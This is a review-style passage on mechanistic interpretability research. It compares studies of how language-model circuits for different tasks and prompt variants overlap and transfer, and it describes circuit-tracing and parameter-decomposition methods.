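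If language had its own network inside these models, formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and little with functional ones. The table gives the median overlap and cross-task faithfulness over pairs of tasks:

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplies the circuit |

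Overlap was low everywhere and hardly depended on the type of task, but it was well above the 0.01 expected for two random circuits with 2% of the edges each. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between finding a country's capital and finding a capital's country. IOI, box tracking and coloured objects formed a looser group with an average overlap of 0.27. To test whether functional tasks overlapped with formal ones only because their prompts are in English, Hanna and colleagues added symbolic arithmetic and a task of repeating a random token. These two overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, about as much as the other functional tasks did.

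Cross-task faithfulness did separate the two groups. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a cluster apart from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with nodes or neurons instead of edges. They use "neurons" to mean the individual entries of each component's output vector.

The median score of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. Formal circuits are more like each other than like functional circuits, but they are far from interchangeable, and no single set of parts handles grammar.

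Hanna and colleagues also found that every MLP block in a model belonged to every task's circuit, and that most edges common to all circuits connected one MLP block to another, at all depths. They call this the MLP backbone. Excluding it cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. They conclude that the backbone drives most of the overlap, which is hard to reconcile with so small a drop.

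### The same sum in different words

The tasks in that study differ in both wording and the ability they require, so two circuits could resemble each other just because their prompts look alike. Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks to separate the effect of wording from that of ability. They asked for the answer to a calculation such as 2 * 1 + 3, for the answer to the same calculation in words ("two times one plus three"), and for the expression to be spelled out in words without being calculated. The first two tasks need the same ability but use different vocabularies. The first and third have the same expression as input but need different abilities. The seven other tasks included three grammar and vocabulary tasks like those of Hanna and colleagues, school word problems, and two parsing tasks, one on sentences and one on arithmetic expressions.

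The researchers found circuits with EAP-IG in five models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the results could depend on where they drew the circuit boundary, they set it in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set that recovered 85% of the task's performance. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task they tested it on.

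| Circuit found on | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for the two kinds of sum were interchangeable. They also shared more edges than the circuits for most pairs of tasks, whereas the circuits for sums and for spelling out the same expression did not overlap especially much. Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits depend on the ability a task requires, not on its vocabulary. Arithmetic and grammar remained separate under all three boundaries in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers clustered the tasks in each of the five models, the groupings agreed moderately well between models.

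Some of the raw scores fit this conclusion less well. There was some transfer from grammar to arithmetic, as the agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of the performance on sums, or 40% of what the sums circuit itself recovered. Nothing transferred in the other direction. The spelling circuit also recovered much of the performance on sums, although Kisako and colleagues found that this transfer shrank with the 85% boundary, which made the spelling circuit smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the expression-conversion circuits scored 1.14 on parsing sentences, nearly as high as the parsing circuit's own 1.26.

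The two parsing tasks were the best chance of finding a shared mechanism, because sentences and arithmetic expressions both have a nested structure. Neither circuit could do the other's task well. But the arithmetic task is a poor test, because in Qwen3-8B its own circuit scored 0.57 on it and all the others except the sentence-parsing circuit scored between 0.30 and 0.47. The scores covered only the first token of the answer, so a circuit got credit for favouring "2" when the answer was "2 * 5". When the researchers scored whole answers, the grammar and vocabulary circuits did worse, which separated the circuits more clearly.

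### Shared components, different connections

Two tasks can use the same components but connect them through different edges. Suppose one task sends the output of component A to C and the output of B to D, while another sends A's output to D and B's to C. Ablating A would disable both tasks, even though their circuits share none of these edges.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this pattern in tasks that ask a model to evaluate text, such as rating how similar two sentences are or whether a sentence is grammatical. They traced the 200 most important edges for each task in five models. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits of any two tasks shared at least about half of their components. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits shared fewer edges but still used largely the same components.

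They suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes for the same computation. Their evidence is that the top edges in these models also changed when they traced one task on different portions of its data. If two halves of one task's data give quite different edges, then a low edge overlap between two tasks doesn't show that the tasks use separate mechanisms.

Feldhus and colleagues also tested the components that judging tasks share. For each of three tasks, they found the components common to a version that asks for a rating and a version that asks for a label such as yes or no. They pooled these components and zeroed them, which destroyed the models' ability to judge, and then tested the models on knowledge questions. As a control, they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% with the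 shared components zeroed and to 20% with the random sets zeroed. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 79% to 18% with the shared components zeroed and to 56% with the random sets zeroed.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude from this evidence that Qwen2.5-7B is modular and Gemma-3-12B is entangled. But even in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the judging parts lowered the score by 30 points on questions that involve no judging. The control shows that these parts matter less for knowledge than random parts of the same type. It doesn't show whether they matter more for judging than a knowledge circuit would. Li and Subramani's control does test this.

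### Why the studies seem to conflict

The three studies of task circuits differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Li and Subramani | Hanna and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | heads and blocks, MLP neurons | mainly edges, also heads and blocks, output entries | edges |
| Size of circuit | top 10% of parts for each input, kept if they recur | smallest that recovers 85% | top 2.5%, top 5%, or smallest that recovers 85% |
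| Test | remove the circuit and run the rest | keep the circuit and corrupt the rest | keep the circuit and corrupt the rest |
| Replacement values | zero, repeated with averages | values from a paired corrupted prompt | values from a paired corrupted prompt |
| Score | accuracy | preference for the right answer over a wrong one | preference for the right answer over a wrong one |

Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only the circuit tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests can be right about what they measure and still support opposite conclusions about whether two tasks share a circuit. Suppose task A uses a general MLP block and head 1, while task B uses the same block and head 2. Removing either circuit takes out the block and ruins both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero and the circuits look shared. Keeping only B's circuit leaves out head 1, so task A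 fails, its cross-task faithfulness is zero, and the circuits look separate. Low cross-task faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that two mechanisms have little in common, because one missing part can be enough to cause it.

The replacement values add to this difference. Hanna and colleagues, and Kisako and colleagues, run everything outside the circuit on a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in a single respect, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". The rest of the model still processes normal English about a cabinet, so any general work it does continues, and the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. Zeroing a block also stops its general work. Hanna and colleagues also object, much as Wang and colleagues did, that zero is an unusual value for an activation.

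The number of attention heads in a circuit also changes the overlap, even when all circuits contain the same MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues' node circuits contained about a quarter of a model's heads and blocks on average. In Llama-3 8B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 blocks, that is 264 parts. Two such circuits that shared every block and no heads would have an overlap of

32 / (264 + 264 − 32) ≈ 0.06

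Two circuits made up almost entirely of MLP blocks, like those in Gemma 2 2B, would overlap by 0.85 or more. So both studies can find that every task uses nearly all the MLP blocks and still report very different overlaps.

### Tested explanations and conjectures

Li and Subramani repeated their ablations, replacing each part's activation with its average over the task's corrupted inputs instead of with zero. The specificity gap for EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points, while the neuron gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1. Zero ablation is therefore not the main reason they found so little specificity in heads and blocks. The other two studies replaced each activation with its value on the paired prompt, which Li and Subramani did not try.

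The size of the parts is the best-supported explanation. Within the same models and tasks, and under both attribution methods, neuron circuits were far more specific than circuits of heads and blocks. Hanna and colleagues found a smaller difference, but the two studies define neurons differently. Li and Subramani use the term for the hidden units inside MLP blocks, while Hanna and colleagues use it for entries in the output of every component, including attention heads.

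No one has yet run the following comparisons on a common set of circuits. Neither Li and Subramani nor Hanna and colleagues test whether the same circuits are both specific when removed and sufficient for each other's tasks. Li and Subramani also don't repeat their ablations with the MLP blocks left intact, which would show whether attention heads alone are specific. The most direct test of whether tasks use the same components differently would be to cut only the edges in a task's circuit and leave its components' other connections intact.

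Why tasks share components is still conjecture. Li and Subramani consider the three explanations described in the first section: general work by MLP blocks, reuse of common steps, and superposition. The specificity of neurons fits superposition, or the packing of unrelated circuits into one block, since every task would need a block that contained separate neurons for each task. But a block could also use some neurons for general work and others for task-specific work.

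Li and Subramani also wonder whether models larger than those they tested, which had at most 4 billion parameters, might have circuits that are both consistent and specific. Feldhus and colleagues' results suggest that size isn't the only factor. By their test, the judging parts were separate from knowledge in Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters but entangled with it in Gemma-3 at 12 billion. In Gemma-3 at 27 billion, removing the judging parts (three MLP blocks) hardly affected performance on multiple-choice and true-or-false knowledge questions, but it still made the model worse at completing factual statements without answer choices.

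## Whether one task uses one mechanism

Calling a subgraph the addition circuit suggests that the model uses it for every sum, or at least for every sum like those tested. Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's inputs far more than neurons do. But a component that recurs might do different things on different inputs. The usual methods for finding circuits wouldn't detect this, because they average each edge's attribution score over a whole dataset and return one circuit, whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

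### Mixing two tasks in one dataset

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao applied these methods to datasets that each mixed two tasks. They drew each pair from IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then completes "Box D contains the". They found each circuit with EAP-IG on 600 examples, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new examples of each task. The table shows one pair of tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

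| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit can't do entity binding and the entity-binding circuit can't do addition, but the mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the circuits made for them. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and attribution methods, between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

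Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose an edge scores 10 on every sum and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, while most edges score close to 0 on both. Its average over the mixed dataset is 5, which still ranks it near the top. Edges that matter only for entity binding are included for the same reason. The 5% limit probably helps too, since Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained at most 3% of a model's edges and 5% could often hold two of them.

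The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. When IOI made up 30% of a dataset that otherwise contained repeated sequences, the circuit found in GPT-2 small recovered 88% of what IOI's own circuit recovers. At 40%, it recovered as much as IOI's own circuit.

In all ten pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. Patching each edge directly, which was computationally feasible only in GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern. The older method EAP gave it in seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the separate circuits for entity binding and IOI could already partly perform each other's tasks. In the other, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. They conclude that circuit discovery can, but doesn't always, merge two mechanisms without this showing in the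 faithfulness score.

### Variants of one task

An ordinary dataset could be an unintended mixture of this kind. To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the difficulty (such as IOI with three people instead of two), some changed the wording or word order, and some changed the vocabulary (such as "Person X" instead of a name). For each pair of variants that differed in one respect, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise, typically about 0.06, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

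| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Its most striking case uses prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth object scores 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit for questions about the first object scores only 0.27 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own questions, but its table gives 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit does transfer to questions about the first object, scoring 1.22. Edge overlap is 0.60–0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between the circuits for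 the first and eighth.

The researchers suggest that one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. The criterion may also produce some one-way transfer, because it treats only low scores as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the full model's preference for the right answer. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit describes the model's behaviour on short lists poorly.

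The count of failures also doesn't reflect their size. On addition, every circuit scored at least 0.90 on every variant, and none fell more than about 0.03 below the variant's own circuit. Two pairs count as one-way only because the noise on this task is even smaller than these gaps. Addition circuits carried over well between symbols and the tested phrasings, consistent with Kisako and colleagues' finding that circuits for sums in numerals and in words are interchangeable.

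The seven pairs of variants in which each circuit fails on the other variant are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, one of these pairs is IOI with names and IOI with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the label circuit scored 0.83 on labels and the name circuit scored 0.56. On names, the name circuit scored 0.73 and the label circuit scored 0.60. Other failures are smaller, such as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the eighth-object circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth object and the fourth-object circuit scored 0.98.

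Edge overlap adds little to this evidence. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so most of the difference between variants also appears between two searches on the same kind of prompt. Kisako and colleagues also found that overlap and cross-task faithfulness disagreed, and suggest that a few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks. Counting all edges equally would then underrate those edges.

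Variation between searches also matters for the transfer test. The noise estimate resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a second search on the same variant would find a better or worse circuit. This could explain a shortfall of 0.06, but hardly a fall from 0.93 to 0.27. The researchers warn that some drops may reflect a harder task rather than a different mechanism. For example, GPT-2 small answers only 61% of the three-person IOI prompts correctly.

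### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge on each example separately, and record which edges hold 99% of that example's total attribution.
2. Compress these records to 20 numbers per example, and group similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Find one circuit for each group with an existing method such as EAP-IG.

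This worked in all three models on mixtures of different tasks. Every group contained examples of a single task, and each group's circuit was mostly faithful to its own task and not to the others. Random groups of the same sizes produced circuits that were faithful to all the tasks.

Variants of one task were harder to separate. On the seven pairs that fail in both directions, the clusters matched the variants well. All the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, different clusters' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

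The researchers helped the method reach even these results by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants. Their automatic rule for choosing this number split mixtures of two or three variants into a median of ten clusters. They treat each cluster as a hypothesis to test, and acknowledge that the method depends on attribution scores reflecting the model's mechanism.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clustering perfectly separated sums such as "10 + 50 =" from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", yet the circuits for these two formats are nearly interchangeable. A cluster can therefore reflect only prompt format, so whether it marks a different mechanism needs testing.

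### The IOI circuit on changed sentences

The strongest case for one mechanism across several kinds of prompt comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit follows a rule that drops any name that occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this rule should fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives someone a drink. Both names then occur twice, so the rule leaves no answer, but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. A third version mentions Mary three times.

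| Mentions of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on both new kinds of sentence, with 1.3 and 2.6 times the model's logit difference. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The circuit's heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John", because the original sentences did not repeat "Mary". The test replaces all their other inputs with an average. The circuit therefore detects only that "John" is repeated, and steers the later heads towards "Mary" however often "Mary" occurs. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

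They then used path patching to search for new circuits, and both circuits they found contain all 26 original heads and all 110 original edges. The circuit for sentences with two mentions adds ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary" to the same detecting heads, and the circuit for three mentions adds another ten. These circuits recover a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. So the set of heads stayed the same, and only the connections from particular words changed. How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Head 2.2 tends to attend to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer, but they leave the details to later work.

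One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants, which adds that Mary was talking on the phone, makes almost the same change as Nainani and colleagues did. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' circuits for sentences with and without this addition have an overlap of 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 for Nainani and colleagues' circuits. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group defined its circuits. Nainani and colleagues built on a circuit of about a hundred edges that had been found by hand, while Rai and colleagues took the top 5% of the model's edges, about 1,600, many of which may vary from one search to the next.

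The same components can still receive different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt. They start from a head that attends from one word to another and split the output of every earlier component into pieces, along directions that the head's weights can read. They then remove the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, which they call signals, become the edges of the circuit, and they repeat the process for the earlier heads. This method needs no corrupted prompt and no average over a dataset.

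The resulting IOI circuits form distinct clusters, which depend on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads in different clusters receive different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. In a comparison of four languages, the circuits reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits. Counting shared components would therefore overstate how much the prompts have in common.

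Other methods also support the dependence on name order. Rai and colleagues' clustering separates GPT-2 small's IOI prompts roughly by name order, but groups both orders together in the two larger models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also reports small differences between the two orders, although the features involved mostly match Wang and colleagues' head types. The evidence that the signals have different meanings is weaker. Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe each signal and checked the description on new text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

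Order had a larger effect in Li and colleagues' study of how Pythia-410M weighs two kinds of evidence. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the model's preference between two answers depends on the proportions. They selected heads separately for four arrangements of the symbols. When all the Bs came first, one head accounted for most of the effect, but when all the Cs came first, 12 heads accounted for only about two thirds of it.

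They also selected eight heads for each arrangement and tested them on the others by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite proportions. A score of 1 means this reproduces the full change in the answer, and 0 means it does no better than leaving the heads alone. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. Changing the wording of the request at the end of the prompt mattered much less, with scores of 0.70 to 0.96. The same count can therefore depend on different heads when only the order of the evidence changes.

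### Sums in numerals and in three languages

The variants discussed so far were mostly ones the models could handle. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether reuse of a circuit predicts success on formats that models often get wrong. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

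| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Each circuit is the 1% of a model's MLP neurons that score highest when a problem such as 44 + 22 is compared with its sign-reversed version, 44 − 22. The scores measure how much each neuron contributed to the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the method still works when the model usually fails. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more neurons with the numeral circuit than expected by chance. In every model, accuracy was higher in the languages whose circuits overlapped more with the numeral circuit.

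The correlation is based on only 13 models, some of which belong to the same family. Larger or better-trained models might also have both higher overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons. The results for individual problems are less open to this objection, because they compare problems within one model. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. Correct answers relied on these neurons more than wrong ones did in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero when the numeral circuit contributed little, and higher but far from perfect when it contributed a lot.

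These results suggest that the numeral circuit is nearly necessary for sums in words, but not sufficient. They don't show that the models have a second working mechanism for Italian sums. A model that misreads "quarantaquattro" still outputs some number, and the neurons that produce it will differ from those that add 44. Low overlap may therefore result from the failure rather than cause it, though patching the numeral circuit's neurons did confirm that the circuit's effect on the answer predicts success. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy, and that finding a shared set of neurons doesn't reveal what those neurons compute. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted accuracy better than the circuit did in Spanish and Italian, and about as well in English.

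The degree of reuse also depends on how many neurons a researcher includes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compares the arithmetic neurons for symbols, computer code and word problems. As the circuits grow, the overlap among all three first rises and then falls. The highest-ranked neurons form a small core used in all three formats, and lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one. Arithmetic would therefore seem to use one mechanism if the circuits included only the top neurons, and several if they included many more.

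### Would a single-task network be more uniform?

All these studies use language models, so none of them can show whether broad training causes the diversity. The single-task networks in the earlier sections also had only one input format. Adhikari's network always received three names in the same places, and the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues always received two numbers in the same order. Their uniform inputs may explain their uniform circuits as much as the single task does.

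Even so, two inputs can depend on different parts of such a network while sharing a task and an algorithm. In the earlier example of the Pizza algorithm, the circle at frequency 1 contributed much more to 5 + 4 than to 6 + 3. If a researcher extracted a circuit for each sum from the top-scoring neurons, the neurons for frequency 1 could appear in the first circuit but not the second, although one formula describes both. The heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models might look varied for the same reason.

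A little evidence also suggests that a narrowly trained network can use one mechanism for varied formats. The small model in *Assign and Add* seemed to add in the same part of the network whatever the problem's format. But the evidence was similar activity across formats, which is weaker than successfully transferring one format's circuit to another.

Broad training could still add to the diversity of mechanisms. A language model is trained on sums in tables, prose and code, with different surrounding text and alongside other tasks, and it may have learned each format separately before any common mechanism formed. A single-task network trained on equally varied formats would have some of the same tendency, since its loss doesn't reward using one mechanism for all of them. But a small network has less room for several mechanisms, and weight decay might remove the redundant ones, as it removed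 the memorised solution from Nanda's network.

Researchers could compare the effects of uniform and varied inputs by training small networks from scratch on IOI alone, some on a single sentence pattern and others on all seven variants that Rai and colleagues wrote. They could then repeat the transfer test on the networks trained on every variant. If circuits for names and for labels such as "Person X" still failed to transfer, varied inputs alone would be enough to produce the division. If the circuits did transfer, the division in language models would more likely come from something the small networks lack, such as other tasks, greater size or a different mix of training text.

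## Finding parts without choosing a task first

Rai and colleagues used mixed datasets to show that a circuit can depend on which examples the researcher chose. Other methods divide the whole model into parts before anyone chooses a task, then identify which behaviours use each part. The boundaries then depend on the method's assumptions, chiefly that only a few parts should matter for any one input.

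### Attribution graphs

Interpretable features are usually spread over many neurons, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored replacing the MLP block with a transcoder. This wider layer is trained to closely reproduce the block's output from the same input, with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, whereas the sparse autoencoders that Li and Subramani tested describe the activations at one point in a model.

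Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of several MLP blocks from that layer onwards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, substituted it for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model and built a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
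2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on this prompt.
3. Add an error node wherever the features' combined output differs from that of the real MLP block.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output logits.

Freezing simplifies the last step because each effect becomes the sending feature's activation multiplied by a constant. If features A and B have activations of 4 and 2, and their weights into feature C are 0.5 and −0.25, they contribute 2 and −0.5 to C's input. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds these graphs and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes.

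Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to favour answers of roughly the right size. The other uses their last digits. According to a review of the paper, the last-digit path includes a feature that becomes active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and favours answers that end in 5. If the approximate path favoured every number from 88 to 97, the two paths together would give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

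The last-digit path works like a lookup table. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, and this feature covers two of them, (6, 9) and (9, 6). A sum such as 41 + 22 needs a different feature. Two sums can therefore have few features in common even if the model adds in the same way both times, which may be one reason Li and Subramani saw little reuse of small parts across inputs.

The same feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as when the model predicts a date. For example, a journal that has published one volume a year since 1960 published volume 36 in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. A model completing a citation to that volume can use the entry for 6 and 9 to predict the year. Like the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for sums and months, the feature is part of a step that several tasks need.

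The review also describes prompts that ask for the opposite of a word in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues swapped the features for the operation (antonym to synonym), the word ("small" to "hot") or the language, and the model's answers changed accordingly. The swap to synonyms needed about four times the usual activation in each language, which suggests that the languages share the features for the operation.

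### What the graphs leave out

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the replacement model built from the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Error nodes make up the difference on the prompt under study, but they have no interpretation. If an error node strongly affects the answer, the graph shows that something is missing but not what.

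Because the method freezes attention, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. For IOI in GPT-2 small, such a graph could show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads directed their attention to that name.

Combining graphs from different prompts is even harder. The weights between features are the same on every prompt, so in principle they could form one diagram of the whole model. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe these global weights as quite noisy and say that researchers need the attributions for a particular prompt to get clean circuits. Researchers therefore have to compare separate graphs to find what two tasks share.

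That comparison assumes the features are general enough to appear in more than one graph. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder could, in the extreme, assign a separate feature to every item in its training data. Each graph would then be tiny and accurate, but no two would share a feature, even if the model itself used the same components for different items.

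### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into pieces that sum to the original weights, so it doesn't need a replacement model. It looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD uses attributions to estimate which pieces the model needs on each input, and each piece should be simple.

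The researchers first tried the method on networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One was the toy network of Elhage and colleagues that stores features in superposition. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the features. If it stores five features in two dimensions, the matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column holds one feature's direction. When only feature 3 is active, the output depends mainly on column 3. The correct decomposition is therefore five pieces, each equal to W with all but one column set to zero. A method that looked only for perpendicular directions would find at most two, because the space has only two dimensions. A related method, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), split a network of this size into the expected five pieces.

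Braun and colleagues also report that APD succeeded on a network whose representations extend across layers, and on one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The latter result may not show that APD can separate circuits packed into the same neurons, because *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* later traced that kind of network's advantage to the mixing present in its training targets.

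APD is expensive because each piece is as large as the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here vᵢ is the direction that piece i reads, uᵢ is the direction it writes, and Δ is what the pieces don't cover. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

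The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends this to a whole language model. A second network examines the model's activations and assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then scales each piece by some value between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay in full, while one with g = 0 may stay, disappear or be only partly present. The model's output should hardly change in any of these cases. The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

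| Loss term | What increases it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | the output changes when an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to scale down unimportant pieces |
| Stochastic reconstruction | the output changes when the scaling is random |
| Importance minimality | many pieces are important for one input |
| Frequency minimality | one piece is important for many inputs |
| Remainder | the pieces leave much of the original weights uncovered |

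The reconstruction terms test many combinations because removing all the pieces labelled unimportant at once can hide their effects. If piece A adds 3 to a logit and piece B subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so VPD counts both as important. Testing combinations also discourages the kind of memorisation possible in a transcoder, since a piece made for one input would usually disturb the output when left on for others.

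The frequency term favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs into two narrower pieces, unless the split damages the output. For a piece with g = 1 on n tokens and 0 on all others, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one piece used on 100 tokens, and about 567 in total for two pieces used on 50 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the term partly because some decompositions contained pieces that took part in two unrelated computations.

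### Pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into smaller pieces. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were in use at the end. The model needed 205 of these, about 2%, to process a typical token.

The method found fewer pieces than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though the pieces also cover the attention layers. Early work on GPT-2 small also found few pieces. Neither result shows the dense packing of unrelated circuits that the theory allows, but the method may miss some pieces, and pieces can combine into many circuits.

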